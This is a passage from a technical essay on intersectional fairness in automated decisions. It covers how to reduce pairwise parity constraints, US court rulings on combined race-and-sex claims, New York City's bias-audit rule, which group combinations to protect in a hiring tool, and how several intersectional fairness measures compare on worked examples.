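The lower half is redundant once the constraint applies in both orders. The upper half with $a$ and $b$ swapped gives $r_a \ge r_b/(1+\epsilon)$, and $1/(1+\epsilon)$ is never smaller than $1-\epsilon$. All that remains is the upper half for every ordered pair, which holds exactly when

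$$\max_d r_d \le (1+\epsilon)\min_d r_d.$$

The highest and lowest rates are themselves a pair, so the condition is necessary. It is sufficient because no other pair can have a larger ratio.

To put this into an optimisation problem, the designer adds two variables, $m$ and $M$, and requires

$$m \le r_d \le M \;\text{ for every } d, \qquad M \le (1+\epsilon)\,m.$$

This takes $2|D| + 1$ constraints per outcome, which is 29 instead of 182 for the 14 groups, and 85 instead of 1,722 for the 42 groups. The constraints are linear whenever the rates are linear in the quantities being optimised, as they are in Calmon and colleagues' method, because it optimises the probabilities of changing each kind of record.

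With two outcomes, the same two variables can be used for both. The refusal rate is $1 - r_d$, so the group with the lowest approval rate has the highest refusal rate. One more constraint, $1 - m \le (1+\epsilon)(1-M)$, then covers refusals. The total is $2|D| + 2$ constraints, which is 30 instead of 364 for gender and race, and 86 instead of 3,444 when age is added.

Auditors use the same shortcut. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) summarises any number of groups by dividing the lowest rate by the highest. It tests a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam on eight combinations of gender and race. The false negative rate was 0.24% for Asian women and about 27 times as high, 6.5%, for Black men, the largest ratio among the 28 pairs. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, set out in DCWP's *Notice of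 Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), compares each category's selection rate with that of the most selected category, so 14 groups need 13 comparisons. A tolerance of 0.25 reproduces the four-fifths threshold for selection rates, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

A similar reduction works for differences between rates. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) uses the fact that all rates lie within $\alpha$ of each other exactly when some number $q$ lies within $\alpha/2$ of every rate. Making $q$ a variable gives $2|D|$ linear constraints.

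Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, study reward models, which score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. They call the quadratic number of constraints prohibitive for intersectional groups and instead compare every group with one chosen group. This approximation takes $2(|D|-1)$ constraints for statistical parity, but two groups that are each within five percentage points of the chosen one can be ten points apart. Halving the tolerance would keep all groups within the intended limit but exclude some permissible solutions. For example, rates of 45%, 50% and 55% satisfy a ten-point limit, but if the first group is the chosen one, a five-point tolerance rules out the third. For 14 groups, the approximation needs 26 constraints, only two fewer than Xian and Zhao's exact version.

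### When the reduction fails

Comparing only the highest and lowest rates is not enough when the tolerance differs from pair to pair, as Calmon and colleagues' notation allows. Suppose a designer permits a ratio of 1.1 between neighbouring age bands and 1.25 between the youngest and the oldest. If three bands have rates of 50%, 41% and 50%, the highest-to-lowest ratio is 1.22, which is within the looser limit, but both neighbouring pairs exceed theirs. With arbitrary tolerances, every pair may need its own constraint.

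Tolerances that differ by group are easier to handle. Suppose each group $d$ has a factor $a_d \ge 1$, and the largest permitted ratio between two groups' rates is the product of their factors. All pairs then comply exactly when a single number $c$ satisfies $r_d \le a_d c$ and $c \le a_d r_d$ for every group, which again gives $2|D|$ constraints. Such a $c$ exists because each group defines an interval around its rate on a logarithmic scale, and if every two of these intervals overlap, they all share a common point.

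Some rates, such as the false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong), are not linear in the classifier's decisions because their denominator changes with the classifier. The highest and lowest group rates still determine whether the constraint holds, but optimising under it is harder. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) replace the limit on the ratio between these two rates with a fixed lower and upper bound for each group, then solve a family of such problems with different bounds.

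No version of the reduction shrinks $|D|$, which doubles with every two-valued attribute. For two outcomes, ten such attributes need about 2.1 million pairwise constraints, or 2,050 after the reduction. With 20 attributes, even the reduced form needs about 2.1 million. Well before 20 attributes, many combinations are empty or too small for a reliable rate. The invented lender's 1,000 applicants, for example, could not fill the 1,024 groups that ten attributes produce. Němeček and colleagues avoid listing all the constraints by adding one only when a candidate classifier violates it, and often need fewer than ten constraints.

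Wu and colleagues object that a thousand or more constraints could make the best solution poor or leave no solution at all. Accuracy is a real concern, since adding a constraint can never raise the best attainable accuracy. But no number of parity constraints can rule out every solution on their own, because a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies them all. A problem has no solution only when parity constraints conflict with other requirements, which can happen with just four groups. Calmon and colleagues also limited how much their method could alter individual records, and under one such limit they found no solution on criminal justice data once $\epsilon$ fell to about 0.2.

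### Reference or pairwise

The reference form sets a floor and a ceiling for each group, which makes $2|D|$ linear constraints per outcome. This is only one fewer than the reduced pairwise form, so the number of constraints is a weak reason to prefer the reference form. The important difference is that the reference form fixes the middle of the permitted range in advance, whereas in the pairwise form the optimisation determines it.

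The same $\epsilon$ is also looser in the reference form. If one group is 20% above the target and another is 20% below, their ratio is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The reference tolerance must be at most 1/9, or about 0.11, to guarantee the four-fifths threshold between every pair of groups.

A target copied from past data can preserve old bias even when every group meets it exactly. The invented lender approved 60% of white men and 50% of applicants overall. If it had approved every group at the white men's rate, it would have approved 600 people instead of 500. The additional 100 would have been 50 Black women, 30 white women and 20 Black men. Suppose those shortfalls came from biased refusals, and the lender now adopts its past overall rate of 50% as the target. Thirty approvals move from white men to Black women, which puts all four groups at 50%. White women and Black men stay at the 50% they already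 had, and the lender still approves only 500 people, the total that the biased refusals produced.

Under the pairwise form, the rest of the optimisation problem determines the overall rate, because the constraint does not copy the past rate directly. An objective that rewards agreement with past decisions moves the overall rate towards the past one, but other terms can move it elsewhere. In Calmon and colleagues' criminal justice experiment, a heavy penalty discouraged changing any record from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". With a pairwise tolerance of 0.1, the rate for African-American men fell from 59.3% to 40.4%, while the lowest rate, for white women, stayed at 36.7%. The ratio of those two final rates is 1.10, which is the limit. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the higher rate fell.

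The reference form suits decisions where capacity already determines the overall rate. A university with 200 places and 1,000 applicants can use 20% as its target without consulting past admissions. Where nothing fixes the overall rate, the pairwise form doesn't require the designer to justify a target, and the designer can still add a floor to prevent uniformly low rates. In the reduced form, adding the single constraint $m \ge 0.4$ guarantees every combination an approval rate of at least 40%.

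## Deciding which attributes and combinations to protect

The number of groups and constraints depends on which attributes designers list and how finely they divide each one. Most of the attributes come from anti-discrimination law, but US courts have disagreed about whether the law also protects combinations of them.

### Combined claims in court

The best-known dispute began at a General Motors plant in St. Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company employed one Black woman there before 1970, as a janitor. Other women, none of them Black, made seats and upholstery in the plant's "cushion room". General Motors opened its other departments to women in May 1970 and hired 154 Black women by the end of 1973, 137 of them in the final year. In January 1974, during a recession, it laid off workers hired after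 late May 1968. Every Black woman at the plant except the janitor lost her job.

Five of the women sued under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. They argued that the "last hired, first fired" rule carried forward past discrimination against Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had employed women before Title VII took effect. It dismissed the race claim, which it thought belonged with another case against the company. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) quotes the judge's fear that new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation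 and combination" would open a Pandora's box.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court rulings, and sent part of the case back.

Crenshaw argues that the trial court defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under those definitions, Black women are protected only where their experience matches that of one of those groups. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination faces the same problem, because he cannot prove race discrimination if his employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination if it treats Black men well. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a man's claim for combining two grounds.

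Recognising the combination did not always help the plaintiff. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw also discusses, a Black woman wanted to represent all the women at her company. The Ninth Circuit doubted that she could represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. They held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs between 1976 and 1979, while white men held at least 70%. But promoting only two Black women would have brought their share to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

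In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit accepted the kind of claim that the St. Louis court had rejected. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, applied for a post at a Texas non-profit, which gave it to a Black man. The trial court found no race discrimination, because the successful candidate was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the trial court should also have considered race and sex together. An employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women, so treating those two groups well is not a defence.

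The majority relied on the word "or" in Title VII's list of grounds and on the House of Representatives' refusal to limit the sex ground to discrimination based "solely" on sex. They also noted that courts already protected some subgroups of women, such as mothers of young children. They reasoned that it would be illogical to protect women singled out by a neutral second factor but not women singled out by race, which the statute prohibits as a criterion.

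Judge Randall, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with her two colleagues on this point. She explained in a footnote that the earlier cases did not settle whether evidence about white women and Black men is relevant to a combined claim, because none of them involved two protected characteristics. She would have let the trial court first work out how each side could prove its case.

*Jefferies* concerned disparate treatment, whereas a limit on outcome rates addresses disparate impact. In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hotels* (2020), the Tenth Circuit extended combined claims to disparate impact by letting women over 40 sue a casino over layoffs. Some courts have limited how many grounds a claim can combine. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington allowed only one protected trait plus one more, because it feared turning discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra".

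### Rules that measure combinations

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation. The statute takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 form. The implementing rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adds the requirement to combine them, with separate calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for their intersections. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

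Under the rule, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest category's selection rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category scoring above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio. It therefore requires disparities on single attributes and on combinations of them to be measured, but doesn't limit them. It requires no figures for age, disability or religion.

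An auditor may leave a category out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's size and rate. DCWP's first worked example has 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, so the cut-off is about 51 people. These are five of its 14 combinations:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Auditor may exclude |
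|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | No |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | No |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 | Yes |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 | Yes |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 | Yes |

Native American women are the only group in the example with a ratio below 0.8, and the auditor may exclude them. A reason to do so is that selecting one more Native American woman would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But a tool that disadvantages Native American women could produce the same figures, and excluding the group would remove the warning.

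A percentage is also a poor test of whether a group is large enough to include. DCWP's second example has 168 people, and 2% of 168 is fewer than four, so the auditor must include a group of four Pacific Islander men. Three of them scored above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. But in an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 under the same rule.

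The first example lists a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants, which cannot be right because the rates for Hispanic men and Hispanic women are 43.9% and 43.2%, and an average cannot exceed both of its parts. The counts for the two subgroups give an overall rate of 43.5%, which would lower the Hispanic impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84. Auditors can catch similar errors in real reports by comparing each group's rate with the rates of its subgroups.

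### Rules that name combinations

California's Senate Bill 1137, passed in 2024 and effective from January 1, 2025, amended the state's civil rights, education and employment laws so that the protected characteristics include any combination of them. This rules out the St. Louis court's reasoning in California law. The statute does not limit the number of characteristics in a combination or require anyone to calculate a rate.

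The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex together with another ground that EU law protects, such as ethnic origin, age or disability. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Courts can take the combination into account when they choose a comparator or set compensation. But this definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground except sex. The directive's mandatory pay-gap reports compare women with men, so a gap between disabled women and other employees can go undetected until someone brings a case.

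Section 14 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 would allow a claim of direct discrimination based on a combination of two protected characteristics. Successive governments did not bring it into force, and in April 2025 the Labour government was still seeking evidence on doing so. Even if it were in force, it would not cover a neutral rule that produces unequal rates, because it excludes indirect discrimination. It also would not cover a combination of three characteristics.

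### Disparate impact in late 2026

A more basic uncertainty for US employers is how far a gap in outcomes can still create liability. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the Justice Department's June opinion against the federal guidelines. The department's lawyers objected that the guidelines allow liability based on effects alone and so pressure employers to take race into account. They read the law as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, and would require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

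The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employees can still sue. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the federal four-fifths benchmark but not that provision. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer that finds a gap between combinations of attributes has to look for a better test for everyone.

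The federal categories may also disappear. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to scrap the EEO-1 report, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, describes this as a vote to scrap the report itself. Local Law 144 defines its categories as those that employers must report on that form, so abolishing the report would leave the city's definition tied to a duty that no longer exists. The city could solve this by listing the categories itself. Its enforcement agency is becoming more active in general, and the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive action in its client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

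### How many combinations to protect

None of these rules specifies exactly which groups to constrain. The most ambitious approach is to protect every combination of the chosen attributes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* argues for this on the grounds that disadvantages interact. It cites a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people, in which people of colour, and especially Black respondents, experienced the most serious discrimination. The paper adds that a definition of fairness should protect small minorities and correct differences caused by structural oppression rather than build them into decisions.

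Joint protection also removes the defence that succeeded in St. Louis, because an employer that must report a rate for Black women cannot answer a complaint of discrimination against them by pointing to the white women it employs. A designer who covers every combination also does not have to guess which group a system will harm.

Protecting only single attributes has practical advantages. Every protected attribute is named in a statute, whereas the legal status of combinations varies between jurisdictions. Single-attribute groups are larger, so their rates are more reliable. Accountability is also simpler, because a manager or regulator can read a handful of ratios and ask someone to explain each one. In a long list, some ratios will look bad by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) finds that standard metrics often flag what is essentially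 noise as violations in intersectional groups, while missing significant disparities in larger groups.

These are good reasons to keep the list short and treat small groups carefully, but they are weak reasons to ignore a combination with many members. DCWP's first example includes 164 Black women and 119 Pacific Islanders of both sexes, yet Pacific Islanders get their own row even in the single-attribute table.

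The remaining option is to constrain single attributes and selected combinations. The case for constraining a combination is strong if the law protects each attribute, past cases or research give reason to expect distinct treatment, and the group has enough people to measure a rate. The designer should fix the list before seeing any outcomes, because afterward it is easy to drop or merge the groups that fail.

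If a group is too small, merging it with another is usually better than dropping it, because its members still count towards some constraint. But the combined rate can hide a gap between the original groups, and limits on the groups may no longer guarantee the same limits for single attributes. If a designer merges Native American men and women, for example, "all women" is no longer made up of whole constrained groups, so a limit on the groups no longer implies the same limit on gender. Merging Native American women with Pacific Islander women would preserve the guarantee for gender but break it for race. The designer can repair this by adding an explicit constraint on the attribute that the merger cut across.

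### Philosophical objections to parity across combinations

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, doubts that equal rates across combinations capture intersectionality. Researchers focus on the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, and neglect the intersection of forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism. For example, a pairwise constraint with a single tolerance treats a ten-point shortfall for white men the same as one for Black women. The constraint also ignores what happens after the decision. A firm could hire equal shares of every combination for a job whose unpredictable shifts soon force most single mothers to leave.

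A designer can answer part of this objection. Knowledge of racism and sexism can guide the choice of combinations, and the mathematics doesn't require the same tolerance for every group. Group rates also matter to Crenshaw, who criticises the *Moore* ruling for leaving the plaintiff with too small a sample to prove anything. But she also writes that including Black women in an established framework cannot by itself solve their exclusion. Kong's argument is therefore a reason not to treat parity as sufficient, but it gives an employer no reason to stop measuring a gap that it could fix.

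Kong also objects that parity concerns only how a system distributes outcomes. A system can wrong people by how it portrays them or by giving them no say in its design, even when selection rates are equal. This objection is correct whichever groups are protected. An employer has to address these harms in other ways, for instance by asking applicants and staff which job requirements exclude them.

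Ovalle and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed how 30 papers on AI fairness discuss intersectionality. The papers overwhelmingly reduced it to optimising a fairness metric over demographic subgroups and neglected their social context. Where they mentioned power, they mostly meant power within the process of building AI. The review is good evidence of what researchers leave out, but it does not test whether constraining subgroup rates helps the people in those subgroups. A designer can meet much of the criticism by recording who chose the groups and why, and by claiming only that certain rates are close to equal.

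### Which groups count if every group can be split

A harder objection is that the list of combinations has no natural end. Black women can be divided by age, then by disability, religion and class. Kong argues that researchers must either keep splitting groups indefinitely or stop at an arbitrary point, which leaves room for the gerrymandering that joint constraints were supposed to prevent.

Dividing people into ever smaller groups does not work if it continues until each group has one member. The selection rate in each group is then either 0% or 100%, so exact parity would require the system to accept everyone or reject everyone, unless it decided by lottery. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the difficulty is moral as well as statistical. More data would make smaller groups measurable, but it would not show which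 of them matter. Size cannot settle the question either, since a group does not lose its claim to fair treatment because it has few members.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen ties discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member shapes social interactions across many contexts. Disabled Black women plausibly form such a group, whereas left-handed Black women do not. This gives a reason, independent of sample size, to stop dividing groups further. People will dispute where to draw the line in some cases, but the choice is not arbitrary if whoever makes it can give reasons and revise it.

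A list of socially salient groups can miss people whom an automated tool disadvantages. Such a tool might penalise a group that no human employer would notice, such as people who use a particular résumé template. A constraint on a protected group may catch this if the penalty harms that group, but no list of socially salient groups will catch a penalty that falls evenly across them. There is still a case for a reasoned list, but it does not cover everyone who could suffer a disadvantage.

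### Causal reasons for choosing a combination

Whether parity is the right goal depends on why the groups' rates differ, which the rates alone do not show. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* contrasts two causal pictures. In one, groups differ in merit or risk, and fair decisions reflect those differences, however unequal the outcomes. In the other, racism, sexism and poverty have already affected the measured merit. In college admissions, for example, chronic stress and worse access to healthcare can lower a student's grades. If underlying potential is similar across groups, outcomes would be roughly equal without those influences, so parity is a sensible target.

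That argument depends on an assumption about potential, and the paper allows for exceptions, such as applicants' choice of university department. An employer should therefore assess each requirement separately. Requiring a certificate that is necessary for the job might justify a gap. A preference for unbroken employment is harder to defend if its main effect is to exclude women who have cared for children.

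Causal reasoning can also identify combinations that need their own constraint. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, show how to express some claims about intersectionality as testable causal claims, such as the claim that being a Black woman has an effect beyond the separate effects of race and gender. The invented lender fits this pattern. It approves 60% of white men and 50% each of white women and Black men. Subtracting ten points for gender and ten for race would give an approval rate of 40% for Black women, but the lender approves 35%.

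However, the size of the extra effect depends on the scale. In the accumulating example, with rates of 50%, 40%, 40% and 32%, adding the two gaps gives an expected rate for Black women of 30%, so they do slightly better than expected. Multiplying the ratios gives 32%, so there is no extra effect. Either way, their rate is 18 points below white men's. An interaction is therefore a good reason to protect a combination, but not a necessary one.

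*Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) uses a causal model to help a designer decide which effects of protected attributes to remove from a ranking. In one example, a moving company ranks job applicants partly by a weight-lifting test. The designer draws a diagram of how race and gender affect the test and the final score, then decides whether the test is a legitimate route for gender to affect the ranking. The method estimates the score each applicant would have had as a member of one reference combination, such as white men, and ranks applicants by those scores. Gender differences in lifting ability still affect the ranking if the designer accepts the test as legitimate; otherwise, the method removes their effect too.

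The result depends on the diagram's accuracy, and estimating separate effects for each combination needs data on all of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, raise a more basic objection: many features in such diagrams are part of what it means to belong to a sex, so a model cannot treat sex as a separate cause that acts on them. An employer can avoid that dispute by testing only the effect of an applicant's name. It can submit the same résumé under four names, suggesting each combination of two races and two genders, and compare the tool's scores. This test needs no minimum number of applicants, but it detects only differences caused by the name, so a tool that penalises career breaks would pass.

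### A worked choice for a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses an automated tool to screen the résumés of the 2,571 applicants in DCWP's first example. It wants every protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Before looking at the rates, it decides to give a group its own constraint only if the group has at least 50 applicants, so that no single decision changes the group's rate by more than two percentage points. This minimum is a convention and does not make the rates statistically reliable.

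| Combinations | Applicants | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, white women | 412, 385 | Keep both | Title VII protects them too, and leaving them out could remove the highest rate from the comparison |
| Black men, Black women | 226, 164 | Keep both | *DeGraffenreid* and *Jefferies* show how a combined rate can conceal discrimination |
| Hispanic men, Hispanic women | 205, 190 | Keep both | Each is large, and merging them would save one constraint at the risk of hiding a gender gap |
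| Asian men, Asian women | 321, 295 | Keep both | Stereotypes about Asian men and women differ, so the tool may have learned different patterns from past hiring |
| Men and women of two or more races | 115, 98 | Keep both | Assigning them to one race would misclassify them, although a good overall rate says little about any one background |
| Pacific Islander men | 87 | Keep | The group is above the floor |
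| Pacific Islander women | 32 | Cover through a constraint on all 119 Pacific Islanders | Among Asian women they would be only a tenth of the merged group, whose rate would barely reflect theirs |
| Native American men, Native American women | 24, 17 | Merge, and set a constraint once there are more data | Even the merged group has only 41 people |

The employer could reach the floor for Native Americans sooner by adding data from other employers that use the same tool, which DCWP permits in an audit if the employer contributes its own data. Combining Native Americans with Pacific Islanders would also make a large enough group, but no law or known pattern of discrimination applies specifically to the combined group. Until more data arrive, a staff member can reasonably read all 23 rejected applications from Native Americans.

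The employer also considers age. For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 fictitious job applications and found stronger evidence of age discrimination against women than against men. This finding and *Frappied* are good reasons to protect women over 40. Crossing age with all 14 combinations would make 28 groups and push several more below the floor, so the employer crosses age only with sex, which makes four groups averaging about 640 people. It leaves out disability because US law generally stops employers from asking about it before a job offer. Instead, it offers an alternative to automated screening. DCWP requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative, but not to provide one.

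This makes 16 constrained groups: 11 combinations of race and sex, Pacific Islanders as a whole, and the four groups by age and sex. Those four include everyone whose age and sex the employer knows, so a limit on them also covers men and women overall. Every race has at least this overall protection except Native Americans, who depend on the manual review for now. The example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. They outnumber Black men, so the employer should try to reduce that number before the next audit.

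The employer looks at the rates only after this step. The impact ratio is 0.98 by sex alone, and no race has a ratio below 0.84. Among the constrained combinations of race and sex, Black men have the lowest ratio, 0.806, which is barely above the limit. The ratio for Black women is 0.876. An employer that chose to protect only Black women after reading the court cases would have missed Black men, the group closest to failing.

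## Choosing a measure that covers combinations

A designer who has chosen which combinations to protect still has to summarize their rates in one number and set a limit on it. Researchers have proposed several measures for doing this, and a system can pass under one and fail under another, mainly because some give less weight to a gap when the group is small.

The earlier example of accumulating gaps is a convenient test case. Its four equal-sized groups have selection rates of 0.50 (white men), 0.40 (white women), 0.40 (Black men) and 0.32 (Black women), and the overall rate is 0.405. In the formulas, $r_s$ is the selection rate of group $s$, $r$ is the overall rate and $\pi_s$ is the group's share of the population.

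### Measures that compare rates directly

Differential fairness, the measure from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, is the largest absolute log ratio between any two combinations $s$ and $t$ on any outcome $y$:

$$\epsilon = \max_{y}\,\max_{s,t}\,\left|\ln\frac{P(y\mid s)}{P(y\mid t)}\right|.$$

In the test case, the largest ratio for approvals is 0.50/0.32, whose logarithm is 0.446. The largest for refusals is 0.68/0.50, whose logarithm is 0.307. So $\epsilon$ is the larger logarithm, 0.446.

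Covering every outcome matters when one is rare. In the paper's example, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The employer hires 93% of the higher-scoring group and 31% of the other, a ratio of three. But it refuses 7% of the higher-scoring group and 69% of the other, a ratio of ten, and this larger ratio determines $\epsilon$, which is 2.34.

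The paper derives two guarantees from $\epsilon$. First, whatever non-negative values someone assigns to the outcomes, one group's expected value is at most $e^\epsilon$ times another's, or 1.56 times in the test case. Second, the same factor limits what an outsider can infer about an applicant's group from a decision. If an applicant is equally likely to be a white man or a Black woman before the decision, learning that the lender approved the applicant moves those odds to 1.56 to 1.

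Bias amplification, a variant of this measure, is the $\epsilon$ of the model minus the $\epsilon$ of the training data, so it measures only the disparity that the model adds. An ordinary neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, had an $\epsilon$ of 0.90, which was 0.35 higher than that of the data. The paper calls this variant politically more conservative, since a model that faithfully reproduces past disparities scores zero.

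Another variant computes $\epsilon$ within each level of a legitimate explanatory variable, such as university department, and reports the largest value. Contrary to Theorem VII.1 of the paper, a limit met in every department may not hold for the whole university. Suppose one department admits 90% of its applicants and another 10%, with no gender gap in either. If 80% of men apply to the easier department and 80% of women to the harder one, the university admits 74% of men and 26% of women. The overall $\epsilon$ is then 1.05, even though $\epsilon$ is 0 within each department. A designer who conditions on department should also report the overall figure.

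Ghosh and colleagues use the lowest-to-highest ratio, $\min_s m(s)/\max_s m(s)$, which divides the lowest group's value of a metric $m$ by the highest group's. It works for any metric that applies to one group, such as a selection rate or a false negative rate. If the metric is already a ratio of two groups, they compute it for every ordered pair of groups and take the smallest value. For selection rates, the test case gives 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. This is $e^{-0.446}$, so the measure carries the same information as differential fairness whenever the favourable outcome has the larger ratio.

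*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) traces this comparison to the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequalities but wanted the worst-off to do as well as possible. The ratio does not implement that principle because, like any pairwise constraint, it does not measure how low the rates are overall.

### Measures that weight gaps by group size

Subgroup fairness, as Kearns and colleagues define it for selection rates, requires

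$$\pi_g\,|r - r_g| \le \gamma \quad\text{for every group } g \text{ in the subgroup class.}$$

For Black women the left side is 0.25 × 0.085 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1% of the whole population. Approved Black women make up 8.0% of all applicants, and they would make up 10.1% if they were approved at the overall rate. The size-weighted gap for white men is slightly larger, 0.25 × 0.095 ≈ 0.024. The measure treats gaps above and below the overall rate the same way, so white men determine the smallest $\gamma$ the system can meet. For false positive rates, the formula is the same except that the weight is the share of the population who belong to the group and have a negative true label.

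Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) starts from the people who received each outcome. It asks how much more common a group is among the approved than among the refused:

$$\text{MSD} = \max_S\,\big|P(S\mid\text{approved}) - P(S\mid\text{refused})\big|.$$

The maximum difference covers every combination of values for any subset of the attributes. White men have the largest difference, 0.099, because they are 30.9% of the approved and 21.0% of the refused. The difference for Black women is 0.088.

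Němeček and colleagues prove that any group's discrepancy equals its size-weighted gap divided by $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the overall approval rate, so the same group is always worst on both measures. But the two measures' numerical limits are not interchangeable. An MSD limit of 0.1 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.025 if the system approves half of all applicants, and to 0.002 if it approves 2%.

Mutual information measures how much an outcome reveals about a person's combination of attributes. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, build a family of fairness measures on it. For selection rates with two outcomes, their measure equals

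$$I = \sum_s \pi_s\left[r_s\ln\frac{r_s}{r} + (1-r_s)\ln\frac{1-r_s}{1-r}\right].$$

The measure is zero exactly when all groups have the same rate, and it handles any number of groups and outcomes without pairwise comparisons. The test case scores 0.0085, about 1.3% of the highest value possible at this overall rate. Neither figure is easy to relate to a legal threshold. Monnier and colleagues warn that raw values for different criteria, such as selection rates and accuracy, are not on a common scale.

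### A measure that tolerates some large gaps

Molina and Loiseau keep the log ratio but allow a stated share of comparisons to exceed the limit. The comparisons are the random ones from their bound for dependent attributes, each between two people who received the same outcome. If $U$ is the absolute log ratio between their groups' rates for that outcome, the system is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-probably intersectionally fair when

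$$P(U > \epsilon) \le \delta.$$

In the test case, 4.9% of comparisons are between a white man and a Black woman on approvals, where $U$ is 0.446. Another 7.1% are between the same two groups on refusals, where $U$ is 0.307. A tolerance of 10% is enough to exclude the approval comparisons but not the refusal comparisons as well, so $\epsilon$ is 0.307. With a tolerance of 1%, $\epsilon$ returns to 0.446.

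The authors give practical reasons for the tolerance. An algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is arguably fair to an extent, and its operator may be able to compensate that person directly. Guaranteeing parity for groups that a company almost never serves could also greatly reduce accuracy. The measure has the technical advantage of staying finite for continuous attributes, whereas the largest log ratio can be infinite even when the attributes follow a normal distribution.

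### When the last group shrinks to 1%

Now suppose Black women are only 1% of the population and the other three groups 33% each. Everyone's selection rate stays the same.

| Measure | Four equal groups | Black women at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Differential fairness, $\epsilon$ | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Size-weighted gap, Black women | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Largest size-weighted gap (white men) | 0.024 | 0.022 |
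| Subgroup discrepancy, Black women | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (white men) | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Probabilistic $\epsilon$ with 10% tolerance | 0.307 | 0.223 |
| Mutual information | 0.0085 | 0.0047 |

Black women's chances and the two measures based on the most extreme rates stay the same. But the size-weighted gap for Black women falls by a factor of 19, and their share of the mutual information falls from 45% to 6%. The probabilistic measure drops to 0.223, the logarithm of 1/0.8, because the tolerated 10% now includes every comparison between white men and Black women. A reader of that figure would think the system only just met the four-fifths threshold.

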